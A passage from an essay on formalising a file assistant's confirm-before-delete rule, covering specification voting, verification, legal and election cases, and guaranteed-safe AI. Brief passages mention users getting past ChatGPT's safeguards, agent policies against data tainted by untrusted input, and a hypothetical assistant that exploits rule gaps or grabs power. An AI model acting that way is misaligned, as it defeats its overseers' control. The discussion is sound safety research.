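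Dai and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 formal specifications of this task. Five were right. Eight made the same mistake of accepting both the correct position and −1 as answers for any list. These eight are complete, because they accept every right answer, but unsound, because they also accept wrong ones. A faulty program that never checks position 1 returns −1 for the list above and still satisfies them. Voting selects the faulty specification, eight votes to five.

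Taking more samples would make matters worse. If the model makes this mistake 8 times in 30 and gets the task right 5 times in 30, the mistake will get more votes than the right reading about three quarters of the time with 30 samples, and more than 99% of the time with 300. A larger sample gives a better estimate of what the model writes most often, which is not necessarily what the user meant.

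Shared errors can also come from the notation. If ten engineers write the file rule in LTL, none of them will produce COUNT, because LTL cannot express it. Their agreement on some other rule would not be evidence against COUNT.

Conferring has a similar effect. The legal coders Witt and colleagues studied wrote much more similar encodings once they had met and agreed on key terms. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites an earlier study by Witt and others that found the same pattern. Agreeing on terms is a sensible way to write consistent code, but once three people have settled a definition together, their later agreement on it counts as one opinion, not three. If the file assistant's engineers decide at a meeting that "confirmed" means "confirmed in the step just before", they will all write IMMEDIATE, and somebody still has to ask the user whether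 that is what she meant.

### Writing the same specification in two languages

To make agreement more informative, Dai and colleagues try to stop a model from repeating its mistakes. They have it write the specification in two artificial languages, which they call contrapuntal after the independent melodies of musical counterpoint. The languages are built so that copying the structure of a formula from one to the other is impossible. The method has five steps:

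1. The model writes ten specifications of the task in ordinary first-order logic. These are the seeds, and some or all of them may be wrong.
2. A program cuts each seed into fragments, in two different ways. The fragments from one set of cuts become the vocabulary of one language, and those from the other set become the vocabulary of the other.
3. A solver checks that both languages can express every seed, and that no seed has the same structure in both. If the check fails, the program tries other cuts.
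4. The model writes ten new specifications in each language, working from the original task.
5. A solver compares the results. The method accepts a specification only if it is equivalent to one written in the other language.

The central part of SESSION, d → O c, can illustrate the cuts, although the method does not use LTL. One language might split the rule into two constructs, "if the assistant deletes, then …" and "the user has confirmed". The other might split it into three, "if … then …", "the assistant deletes" and "the user has confirmed". The model therefore has to put the rule together differently in each language.

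Dai and colleagues compared this method with voting and with a round trip, in which a model translates a formula into English and back, keeping the formula if the result is equivalent. They used HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests) and LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems. A specification counted as correct if it accepted the known correct outputs and rejected an output from every faulty program in the test set. The table gives correctness as a simple average over three model settings, using the looser of the paper's two main standards for solver time-outs.

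| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that are correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 73% | 58% | 49% | 44% |
| Round trip | 65% | 55% | 52% | 29% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 30% | 67% | 9% | 58% |

The method accepts far fewer specifications than voting does, but those it accepts are more often correct. Accepting fewer is partly a strength, because the seeds included a correct specification for only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks, so voting must have accepted wrong specifications for many of the rest. When checking safety rules, no answer is usually better than a wrong one. However, a third of the specifications the method accepted on HumanEval+ were wrong, and the LiveCodeBench figures are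 based on only about 15 tasks per model setting.

Using two languages also doesn't eliminate shared mistakes. On HumanEval+, when two specifications were both wrong, they made the same mistake 25% of the time if both were in ordinary logic and 22% of the time if each was in a different language. On LiveCodeBench, the rates were 10% and 6%. Because the specifications in both languages are made from the same seeds, a mistake in all the seeds can easily reappear in both. In most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the seeds had been right.

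Disagreement between the languages can also be useful. HumanEval task 154 is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another, but the result is left unspecified when the word to be rotated is empty. In ordinary logic, 13 of the model's 22 valid specifications returned "true" for that case, and a group of only 2 returned "false". In one of the artificial languages, 8 out of 10 returned "false", while in the other all 10 returned "true". Either artificial language alone would have made the matter look settled, but comparing them revealed a question to put to the user.

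### Records that somebody else kept

Bae looks at how people have applied a rule instead of asking people or models what it means. Under Korean law, small and medium enterprises receive tax and other benefits, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae wrote a program that applies the law to determine whether a company qualifies, and compared its results with 10,901 of these statements, each covering one company in one year. They agreed in 89% of cases.

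One provision has two plausible readings. When the size limits changed in 2015, companies that had been SMEs under the old rules kept their status until 31 March 2018, even if they were now too big. Ordinarily, a company that outgrows the limits gets a three-year grace period, but the provision says the protected companies "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the grace rule. On one reading, LATER GRACE, this exclusion applies only while the protection lasts, so a company that is still too big in April 2018 then gets its three years. On the other reading, NO GRACE, the exclusion is permanent and the company never gets the grace period.

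The two readings give different verdicts in 189 cases, involving 78 companies. NO GRACE, which Bae had adopted, matches the company's statement in 130 of these cases, and LATER GRACE matches it in the other 59. Of the 78 companies, 51 mostly fit NO GRACE, 26 mostly fit LATER GRACE and one is tied. Across all cases, Bae's program matches 89.1% of the statements under NO GRACE and 88.5% under LATER GRACE. These scores are close because the two readings give the same verdict in 98% of cases.

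With so few cases, small errors in the data can change the result. Bae had used software to extract the statements from the reports, and an audit found that about 2% of the labels were wrong. The split between the two readings was close before Bae corrected them. Bae then checked all 189 cases by hand, and a second person checked them again without knowing the earlier labels. Excluding 19 cases too vaguely worded to classify, NO GRACE still led by 111 to 59.

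Outside records also help distinguish better understanding of the law from closer agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Bae had language models write their own versions of the program from different selections of the law. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fuller selection beat a short fixed list by 2.1 percentage points when Bae's own program was the answer key, but by only 0.6 points when the companies' statements were. Some of this drop follows mathematically from the errors in Bae's program, but according to Bae's analysis, not all of it does, so part of the apparent improvement was closer agreement with Bae.

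The records lose this independence if the author uses them to choose a reading. Bae did this for another detail, the year an ordinary grace period starts, after seeing that one option matched the statements in 280 of 370 disputed cases. Bae then split the companies in half, chose the start year using one half, and tested it on the other, where it again did better (89.2% agreement against 86.8%). This rules out a choice that fits only some companies, but not a mistake that companies in both halves make.

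### When practice itself may be wrong

The companies could be wrong about the law. Financial auditors do not check the companies' own assessments, and only a court could settle what the provision means. Companies that copied last year's wording would also produce misleading records. Nearly all the companies that fit LATER GRACE repeated, word for word, a sentence they wrote while the protection still applied, so they may never have considered whether it still did. By contrast, all six companies that stated when their status ended fit NO GRACE. A company that says it is not an SME also gives up benefits, so carelessness or wishful thinking is less likely to explain its statement.

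Bae treats the statements as evidence rather than authority, and also relies on the provision's wording, its purpose and a practising lawyer's opinion. This seems right. Anyone defending a reading has to explain why practice contradicts it when it does, and even when practice supports the reading, still has to argue that the practice is correct.

People sometimes knowingly depart from a rule. Police officers tolerate a little speeding out of leniency, not because they think the limit is higher than the sign says. An engineer who tested her program against their tickets would wrongly conclude that it is higher. The Korean companies, by contrast, were trying to apply the rule. Records of people trying to apply a rule are better evidence of what it means, though the tickets may be better evidence of what people would tolerate.

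The file assistant's logs raise the same difficulty. Suppose users hardly ever restore a file after the assistant has deleted several on one confirmation. This could mean that RUN matches what they wanted, or that they didn't notice the files were gone. The engineer can ask users about a sample of these deletions and whether they wanted each one. If they say no, she should give their answers more weight than their failure to restore the files. Users may also change their minds about the rule when they see what it permits. Philosophers call this process of adjusting rules and verdicts to each other "reflective equilibrium".

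### Tracing each rule back to a clause

When a policy runs to hundreds of lines, nobody will ask users about every case, and there may be no records. The engineer can at least check that the formal rules match the text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that use tools such as email and databases. Its system, FORGE, checks each action against the policy before allowing it. The policy is written in Datalog, a logical language for databases, and a language model can translate it from English. One English rule forbids sending information outside the organisation if the message "is influenced by untrusted input and carries sensitive data". The Datalog version denies an action if it is an external send, is tainted by untrusted input and contains a secret, so each condition matches one in the text.

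Palumbo and colleagues check a translation for coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means that each relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule representing it, and faithfulness means that the text justifies each formal rule. A missing clause fails the coverage check. Without that check it would be easy to overlook, because FORGE applies a default when no rule allows or denies an action. A forgotten prohibition therefore becomes a permission if the default is to allow, and a forgotten permission becomes a prohibition if the default is to deny.

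These checks can't separate the four file rules, however, because the text has one clause, each candidate has one rule, and the clause justifies all four rules about equally well. A strict reviewer might even reject PER-FILE, which requires the user to have confirmed the deletion of that particular file, because the text never mentions a particular file. Yet PER-FILE is the only one of the five that protects the thesis, so a rule can fit the text and still miss what the writer wanted.

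Another check is to translate the rules back into English. This works best if the translator has not seen the original, since she may otherwise unconsciously restore what the formal version lost. The translation also has to be precise. Careful translations of IMMEDIATE and COUNT would read "only if the user confirmed in the step just before" and "no more deletions than confirmations", and the user could easily choose between them. A looser translator might turn both into "only if the user has confirmed", which matches the original perfectly but hides the difference between the two rules. Incomplete explanations of this sort made the programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues less accurate and more confident. Leaving the whole round trip to a model is riskier still, given the low scores in the table.

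*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that language models usually produce valid formal syntax but often get the meaning wrong. It finds that the best current methods, which break the translation into smaller steps or ask the user to resolve ambiguities, reduce these errors but don't guarantee that none remain. Large projects therefore rely on spot checks. For *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces agents' policies through the computer's operating system, a model translated 607 policies in 34 minutes, at about 3 cents each. Two other agents checked every translation, and people reviewed a random sample of 100.

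The checking agents may miss the same errors as the translator, which makes the human review of a sample important. Even with perfect reviewers, there would be about a 5% chance that 16 wrong translations among the 607 would all go undetected because none were sampled. If the reviewers overlooked half of the wrong translations they saw, as the programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues did with assertions, about 35 wrong translations would have the same chance of all going undetected. Errors are also likely to be subtle, because 28% of the policies use conditions such as "after" and "since", and RUN and IMMEDIATE differ only in a condition of that kind.

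## What formal verification settles and what it leaves open

After an engineer translates a policy into a formal specification, she still has to make sure that the assistant obeys it. She can use formal verification to prove that a particular system satisfies a particular specification, under stated assumptions about the system's environment. The proof covers every sequence of events those assumptions allow, including ones that no tester would have tried.

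Suppose a deletion routine has a single yes-or-no variable, *armed*, that starts as "no", becomes "yes" when the user confirms, and never changes back. The routine deletes a file only when *armed* is "yes". To prove that the routine satisfies SESSION, an engineer shows that *armed* is "yes" only if the user has confirmed. This is true because *armed* starts as "no" and only a confirmation can change it. Every deletion therefore comes after a confirmation, as SESSION requires.

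The same routine fails IMMEDIATE, because it can produce *cnd*. Suppose the engineer adds a line that resets *armed* to "no" after every event except a confirmation. The new routine satisfies IMMEDIATE and therefore also SESSION, COUNT and RUN, because IMMEDIATE is the strictest of the four candidates. The engineer now has five valid proofs, and none of them is evidence about which rule the user wanted.

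The proofs also assume that each message the routines receive from the confirmation dialog represents one click. If the network delivers a message twice, a routine that follows COUNT receives two tickets for one click and may delete two files. Its log then shows *ccdd*, which COUNT allows, although the actual history was *cdd*, which COUNT forbids. A duplicate that arrives late can also restore a permission that has lapsed under IMMEDIATE or RUN. Duplicates do not affect SESSION, because a second copy of a confirmation permits nothing that the first did not. An engineer can therefore compare candidate specifications by how much she must assume about the world for a proof to be useful, even without knowing what the user wants.

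### Proofs about the candidates themselves

The most useful proofs for choosing between candidate specifications are about the specifications themselves, not any system. Proving that two candidates are equivalent removes the need to choose between them. Proving that one is stricter can settle the choice if people already agree on which kind of error is worse.

Horowitz gives an example from Alaska, where some voters rank the same candidate several times and a regulation requires officials to count the highest of these rankings and "disregard" the rest. One voter ranked Begich first, second and third, and Palin fourth. If the repeated marks become blanks, which Horowitz calls Remove, the ballot has two skipped rankings in a row, and under Alaska's rules it stops counting before it reaches Palin. If the marks stay, which he calls Retain, the vote passes to Palin once Begich is out. A third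 treatment, Hybrid, erases repeated marks when checking for skipped rankings but keeps them when checking for double rankings. Only Hybrid reproduces the published results.

Horowitz proved that, with the other rules held fixed, Remove and Retain each count every vote that Hybrid counts, plus some that Hybrid rejects. Alaska's courts prefer reasonable readings of election law that avoid throwing votes away. Together, the theorem and this principle weigh against Hybrid, though neither would alone. They don't settle the choice between Remove and Retain, because each counts a ballot that the other rejects. Retain counts the ballot described above, and Remove counts one that ranks Begich first and then Begich and Palin joint second.

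Horowitz could not verify the state's software, because it belongs to a private vendor and the public cannot inspect it. She proved that her own counting program produces exactly the outcomes that her formal version of the rules permits. She points out that no proof can show that this formal version matches the statute, so she made it follow the text clause by clause and published the two side by side so that readers can compare them.

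### Test theorems

A test theorem is a general statement that any acceptable candidate should imply. An engineer writes several, ideally before she favours a candidate, and tries to prove each from each candidate. The table applies five of them to the four file rules and to the hospital's consent rule, under which every deletion needs a confirmation since the previous deletion. In LTL, the hospital's rule is G(d → Y(¬d S c)).

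| Test theorem | SESSION | IMMEDIATE | COUNT | RUN | Hospital's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant deletes nothing before the first confirmation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Directly after a confirmation, the assistant may delete a file | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unrelated events never change what the assistant may delete | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Deletions never outnumber confirmations | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
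| A double click permits no more than a single click | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Despite looking trivial, the second theorem rules out G(d → c), the botched version of IMMEDIATE. The hospital's rule passes all five tests, but none of the four original candidates does. An engineer who had considered only those four would have learned from the table that she needed a fifth candidate.

The result depends on whether the user accepts the theorems. If she thinks each confirmation covers one file, so that two clicks cover two files, she will reject the last theorem. But she can answer "should a double click count as one click?" without reading any formula, and her answer applies to infinitely many histories.

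A failed test theorem can also reveal a gap in the rules. Alaska's statute describes an inactive ballot as one that is "no longer tabulated", so an inactive ballot should stay inactive. Horowitz proved that this follows when a ballot has run out of candidates or has two skipped rankings in a row. It does not follow for double rankings under Stop, the reading she adopted. For example, one 2022 ballot ranked Begich first, Bye and a write-in joint second, and then Palin. If Begich had been eliminated first, the double ranking would have made the ballot inactive. If Bye had been eliminated next, a program that rechecks every ballot each round would have reactivated it and counted it for Palin. Horowitz's program avoids this by keeping a list of the ballots that are still active.

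Test theorems can cover far more cases than a simulation. Coppola proved that, ties aside, the order of the constituencies makes no difference under the official reading of the Italian law, and the proof covered all of the roughly 10²⁸ possible orders.

### A rule that two clicks defeat

Proof can also eliminate a candidate by showing that no system could obey it. For example, G(Y c → d) requires the assistant to delete a file in the step directly after every confirmation. The rule is consistent, since *cd* followed only by *n* satisfies it. But if the user confirms twice in a row, the second confirmation takes up the step in which the assistant had to delete a file. Every possible assistant would then break the rule, so there is no need to examine any program.

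The engineer can drop this candidate, or she can assume that the dialog ignores further clicks until the assistant has acted. That assumption makes the rule realizable, but any proof then holds only if the dialog does ignore those clicks.

An impossibility proof does not show that the original aim was mistaken. No system can guarantee that it will never lose a file the user wants, because disks fail. That is a reason to ask for a low probability of loss rather than switch to an unrelated rule that the assistant can obey perfectly.

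### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for errors in three programs that already had machine-checked proofs. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several computers. They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | a duplicated packet makes a server write an old value over a newer one |
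| Verification tools | 3 | a tool overlooks that the prover has crashed and accepts any program |
| Specifications | 2 | an assertion is always true, so it tests nothing |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the errors, then, occurred because the surroundings did not behave as the proofs assumed. The team searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols. Users of four unverified systems reported 12 bugs in the corresponding parts over one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems are larger and far more widely used, and three research prototypes are a small sample. Still, there is good reason to expect verified parts to be more reliable, because a verified property fails only if a developer makes a mistake in the code and the specification or the verifier misses that same mistake.

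One of the two specification bugs was a dispute between rival specifications. The developers of IronFleet, one of the three systems, had set out to prove "linearizability", which roughly means that the group of computers behaves like a single machine. Fonseca and colleagues took this to include carrying out each request exactly once, even if the network duplicates it. They changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of linearizability does not include this guarantee, and that they had known the specification lacked it. Their proof was valid for this weaker definition, and they added a comment to the code noting the missing guarantee.

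Fonseca and colleagues confirmed the gap with a test theorem. They combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value. They recommend that someone other than the specification's author write such tests.

They also built a tool that makes random changes to a program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. It took an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to find a change like the seven-line patch. The engineer can test the file assistant in the same way. If she removes the line that resets *armed*, the proof of SESSION still succeeds but the proof of IMMEDIATE fails, so SESSION is too weak for her if she thinks that line matters.

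### The certified count in Griffith

A flaw in a specification affected a local election in New South Wales in 2012. Under the state's system, candidates who reach a quota of votes win seats, and their surplus votes pass to the voters' next choices. Officials draw the surplus at random from the votes a candidate received in the "last transfer", a term the law does not define.

In the town of Griffith, Paul Rossetto received 79, 0 and 4 votes from three winners' surpluses, then 99 from an eliminated candidate, which took him past the quota. Under the prose of the electoral commission's specification, only those last 99 votes were available for transfer. The pseudocode directly below it, an outline of the program, made all 182 available, and the software followed the pseudocode. Rina Mercuri lost, and Conway, Blom and colleagues (2016) estimate in *An analysis of New South Wales electronic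 vote counting* that using all 182 votes reduced her chance of a seat from 91% to about 10%.

An expert had certified that the specification represented the law, and a testing company had certified that the software represented the specification, but neither noticed the contradiction. Conway and colleagues found it only after days of trying to reconcile their own count with the official one. They are not certain their count is right either, because the law is vague.

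These certificates were human judgements, but a proof would have had the same weakness. Even if an engineer had proved that the software followed the pseudocode, Mercuri's chance would still have been 10%. Formalising the prose as well and checking that it was equivalent to the pseudocode would have exposed the contradiction before anyone voted.

The law is sometimes a worse specification than the software that implements it. In the Australian Capital Territory, when three candidates tie for last place, the law requires officials to go back to the most recent round in which all three had different totals. They may have to return to the first count, where all three tallies are 0. The territory's software goes back only until one of the three has a lower total than the other two, and the electoral authority knew about the difference. A verifier that checked the software against the statute's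 literal wording would report this sensible choice as an error.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to give powerful AI systems guarantees of this kind. They argue that testing alone is not enough, pointing out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Their approach has three components:

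- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone built it successfully. The examples in the last column are new.

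| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the file assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no rule about deletions |
| 1 | people judge the system by intuition | users rate their sessions |
| 2 | a black-box AI interprets a rule in ordinary language | a language model applies "only if the user has confirmed" |
| 3 | handwritten formal rules for limited properties | SESSION, IMMEDIATE, COUNT and RUN |
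| 4 | formal logic with learned components for human concepts | a neural network decides which messages count as confirmations |
| 5 | parts that an AI writes and people audit | an AI drafts a rule for each type of file, and engineers check them |
| 6 | handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | a full definition of harmful data loss |
| 7 | everything people might want in every context | a definition of everything the user could want from the assistant |

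This scale cannot help an engineer choose between the four file rules because all of them are at level 3. A higher level is better only if the specification is right, and a comprehensive definition of data loss leaves more room for mistakes than SESSION does.

World models range from black-box simulators, through causal models that experts have audited, to models that engineers have proved consistent with physics. The top level uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read.

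#### Is an accurate enough world model possible?

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the guarantee can account for the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so a guarantee that accounts for model error can be weak over many steps.

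Their second reply is that an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if its world is predictable enough to model. That may be so, but the only accurate model might be inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit. They accept that accuracy and readability may conflict when the model has to include people, so they suggest specifying a set of actions a person might take and proving the system safe for each. This works for SESSION, which the first routine satisfies whatever the user clicks, but it would not work for "delete only what the user wants deleted", because the possible clicks include mistaken ones.

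The third reply seems the strongest. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. The system can also check these assumptions while it runs and switch to a simpler backup when one fails.

#### Is there anything suitable to prove?

The other main objection is that nobody has a suitable specification for a general-purpose AI. "Harm" is vague, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that an easily measured proxy may match it in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They reply that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the system should optimise. This is fair, but people are likely to rely more heavily on a system called guaranteed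 safe, so a bad specification could do more damage there.

They also propose conditions that are stricter than safety requires, or obeying several specifications at once. For the file assistant, obeying all four candidates means obeying IMMEDIATE, which led to 535 needless prompts in 10,000 sessions in the invented office. Adding more candidates can only forbid more actions, and with enough of them the assistant will never delete anything.

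The proposal is more convincing for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, where the specification can start from a list of those pathogens. It is much harder to see what formula would let a chatbot change someone's mind with a good argument but stop it from manipulating her. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write specifications, partly by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ, but someone still has to judge those cases.

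### Is ease of proof a reason to prefer a candidate?

A rule is of little use if the system breaks it, so it is reasonable to give some weight to how easily one can prove compliance. But suppose SESSION would prevent 60% of unwanted deletions, and the engineer has proved that the assistant obeys it. PER-FILE would prevent 95%, but she has only tests suggesting that the assistant obeys it nine times out of ten. PER-FILE would then prevent about 86% of unwanted deletions and be the better choice. SESSION would be better only if the assistant obeyed PER-FILE less than 63% of the time.

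These figures assume that the assistant's failures are accidental. An assistant that searches for high-scoring plans may find the cases in which it can get away with breaking PER-FILE, which makes a proof that it obeys PER-FILE more valuable. But the same search will find the unwanted deletions that SESSION permits, and a proof that the assistant obeys SESSION does not prevent those.

If engineers give too much weight to ease of proof, they will drift towards rules that are easier to prove but further from what the user cares about. "Delete only what the user wants deleted" depends on the user's state of mind, so they replace it with a rule about clicks. Linking each click to a file is extra work, so they drop PER-FILE for SESSION. The easiest rule to prove is that the assistant never deletes anything, which is true of any assistant with no delete function.

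Some of the difficulty also comes from the tools rather than the rule. An engineer whose verifier accepts only LTL cannot state COUNT. In a language with counters, the proof is as short as the one for SESSION, since it only has to show that the number of unused tickets never falls below zero. Proofs may also become easier to produce. Horowitz, for example, used language models to help construct hers.

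It may be possible to prove something simpler about a larger system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that one can define safety for a whole self-driving car without defining what it means for its camera software to classify every object correctly. For the file assistant, the engineer could keep every deleted file for 30 days and prove that the user can restore it at any time during that period. This proof would not depend on what a confirmation covers. Keeping the files would also make an unwanted deletion much less serious. If losing a file for a while is only twice as bad as a needless prompt, SESSION does the least total harm of the four rules in the invented office, and choosing the wrong rule matters less.

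## Whether consequences are the only ground for choosing

An engineer who prefers SESSION because it is easy to prove has a reason that concerns her own work, not the user's files. One might object that a specification should stand or fall by its consequences alone. But "consequences" can mean two things. A rule's verdicts are its logical consequences, and they follow from the formula even if nobody ever builds the assistant. Its outcomes, such as lost files and needless prompts, are what happens when an assistant acts under it. The objection therefore contains two claims:

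- the verdict claim, that candidates differ in no way that matters except in their verdicts;
- the outcome claim, that engineers should rank candidates by the outcomes they would produce.

Neither the verdict claim nor the outcome claim implies the other. Someone who thinks the assistant must never delete an unconfirmed file, however good the result would be, can accept the verdict claim and reject the outcome claim. Someone who ranks formulas by outcomes has a reason to reject the verdict claim if engineers often misread one of two formulas that have the same verdicts, because that formula will lead to worse outcomes.

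### If two candidates never disagree

The best argument for the verdict claim is that if two candidates give the same verdict on every possible case, every system that satisfies one also satisfies the other, so choosing between them doesn't change what the system may do. The two ways of writing SESSION, G(d → O c) and ¬d W c, are such a pair, and arguing about which is fairer to users would be a waste of time.

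The argument is sound, but it rests on three assumptions that tend to fail in practice: that someone knows all the verdicts, that nobody has to work with the formula, and that the set of possible cases will stay the same.

#### Nobody can inspect every case

An engineer usually has the user's verdicts on a few dozen cases and needs a rule for all the others. A candidate's simplicity can tell her something about the cases she has not seen. Suppose she lists K candidates before asking the user anything, and then tests them on n cases drawn at random from ordinary use. A candidate that is wrong about at least a share ε of such cases passes every test with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that any candidate this bad gets through is therefore at most

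K(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 1,000 candidates, 100 tests and ε = 0.1, the formula gives just under 3%. With a million candidates it gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing, so she would need about 166 tests for the same assurance.

Simplicity helps here because there are far fewer short formulas than long ones, so a short formula that fits 100 verdicts is less likely to do so by luck. She has to fix the language in advance, because any rule can be made short by choosing a vocabulary to suit it. The bound covers only cases like those she sampled, so it gives little protection against an assistant that searches for unusual ones.

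The user's reason for wanting a rule is also evidence, because it lets us predict her verdict on a case she has never judged. COUNT and the hospital's consent rule differ on *ccdd*, in which two clicks are followed by two deletions. If she wants a click for each file because each click approves one file, two clicks approve two files, and *ccdd* is fine. If she wants it because she likes to look again before each deletion, two clicks in a row are only one look, and the second deletion needs another.

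Someone who holds the verdict claim can accept all of this, because simplicity and rationale matter here only as evidence about verdicts.

#### The same verdicts in different words

For sessions of exactly ten steps, one could replace COUNT with a list of the 17,303 histories it admits. The verdicts would be the same, but a reviewer who could spot a mistake in "deletions never outnumber confirmations" would be unlikely to spot one wrong string in the list.

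Equivalent formulas can also differ in how easily people amend them. Suppose the designers add an event *r*, the user revoking permission. In G(d → O c), the engineer replaces O c with ¬r S c, which means the user has confirmed and has not revoked permission since. The other version, ¬d W c, does not restrict anything after the first confirmation, so the engineer has to add a second clause, G(r → (¬d W c)). Both amendments are correct and equivalent, but the second is easier to get wrong.

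The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that people should judge a language by this sort of practical merit. Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, distinguishes questions asked within a language, which its rules help to answer, from the question of whether to adopt the language at all. People can judge that choice only by how useful the language is for its purpose, because adopting a language is not a claim that could be true or false. The purpose determines whether efficiency, simplicity or something else counts most.

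One of his examples is the choice of numbers for positions in space. Every measurement gives a rational number (a fraction), so no experiment could conflict with a physics that used only rational coordinates. But in ordinary geometry the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, which is not rational, and doing without such numbers would cause great complications. Physicists therefore have a good reason to prefer real numbers, although no observation supports them over rational numbers.

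Similarly, an experiment could show which of two equivalent formulas engineers amend correctly more often. The result would not affect what a correctly built assistant may do today, but it could easily affect what next year's version does. The verdict claim therefore holds for the system's permissions but not for the document that people have to maintain.

#### When one step can hold two events

In the original vocabulary, exactly one event happens at each step, so G(d → O c) is equivalent to G(d → Y O c), which requires the confirmation to come at an earlier step. If the assistant's log instead has one row per second, a confirmation click and a deletion can share a row. The first formula allows a session that begins with such a row, because O ("once") includes the present step, but the second forbids it.

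The old verdicts do not settle which formula is right, because the old vocabulary could not describe this case. The reason for the rule makes G(d → Y O c) the safer choice, since the user wanted to approve deletions before they happened, and a row that contains both events doesn't show which came first.

Widening "every possible case" to include every vocabulary anybody might use later would save the verdict claim, but then nobody could ever show that two candidates are equivalent. Among the legal encodings that Vernie and Grabmair compared, pairs with few concepts in common were nearly always equivalent, but only 42% of the pairs with the most in common were. Engineers should therefore specify the vocabulary that a proof of equivalence covers and redo the proof when the vocabulary grows.

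### Outcomes do not supply the standard that ranks them

To rank outcomes, an engineer needs a standard for which outcomes matter and how much. In the invented office, the records did not include *w*, how bad it is to lose a file. The case against COUNT did not depend on *w*, but it still assumed that lost files and needless prompts are both bad.

She also has to decide how to combine harms to different people. Suppose one rule makes 100 users lose a file each, and another makes a single user lose 50. The first causes more total loss, but the second is worse for the person most affected. More data about files would not tell her which comparison to use. If she writes her standard formally, she again has to choose between two consistent specifications, "least total loss" and "least loss to any one user".

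Ranking outcomes can still be useful. People often agree on a standard more easily than on a rule, and a rough standard may be enough to eliminate some candidates. But the ranking's authority comes from the standard, so anyone who rejects the standard can reject the ranking even if they accept all its numbers.

#### Constraints that bind whatever follows

Some people would object to ranking by outcomes even with an agreed standard. The histories *cd* and *dc* both end with the file gone and the user having clicked "confirm", so any score that depends only on the final state treats them alike. But all four candidates admit *cd* and forbid *dc*, because a confirmation given after the deletion is not permission.

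David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes this point about powerful AI in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). He proposes scoring whole trajectories, including the system's actions, because otherwise "the ends may always justify the means". He would also cap the score, giving no extra credit for a probability of success above, say, 98%, because in an uncertain world a system can always make success a little more likely by gaining power. Without a cap, the file assistant might turn on the user's webcam to become slightly more certain that she meant to click.

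A defender of outcome ranking can reply that an unconfirmed deletion is itself a bad outcome and can be penalised in the score. The score then reflects the history, but it still allows trade-offs. Suppose a faulty script is about to delete five files without permission, and the assistant can stop it only by deleting the script, also without permission. An assistant that minimises unconfirmed deletions will delete the script, because that results in one unconfirmed deletion instead of five. An assistant bound by SESSION will not, because SESSION restricts only the assistant's own deletions.

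It seems wrong for the assistant always to stand by in such cases, especially if the files matter a great deal, but an assistant that overrides its user whenever its calculations favour doing so is also worrying. Someone who thinks the constraint binds regardless of the consequences can still compare candidates by their verdicts. To judge *cdd*, she asks whether one click gave permission for both deletions, not how often users regret the second one.

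In practice an engineer can use both methods. If respect for the user's decisions rules out SESSION, she can still consider the burden of prompts and the harm from lost files when choosing between RUN and IMMEDIATE.

### Carnap's criteria applied to the file rules

Carnap had a name for replacing a vague concept with an exact one: "explication". The definition that De Benedetto (2023) quotes from him asks people first to make the vague concept as clear as they can with informal explanations and examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives four criteria for the replacement, each a matter of degree:

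- similarity: it keeps the intended uses of the old concept;
- exactness: it belongs to a clear and precise language;
- fruitfulness: it is useful for stating laws and connects with established theories;
- simplicity: it is the simplest option once the other criteria have had their say.

A new concept can be similar to the old one without fitting all the old cases. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but biologists stopped counting them as fish because the narrower concept was more useful in research.

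The vague concept here is "the user has confirmed". Suppose the user explains that she sometimes selects several files and clicks once for all of them, and that a reminder that appears between her click and the deletion should make no difference.

| Candidate | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
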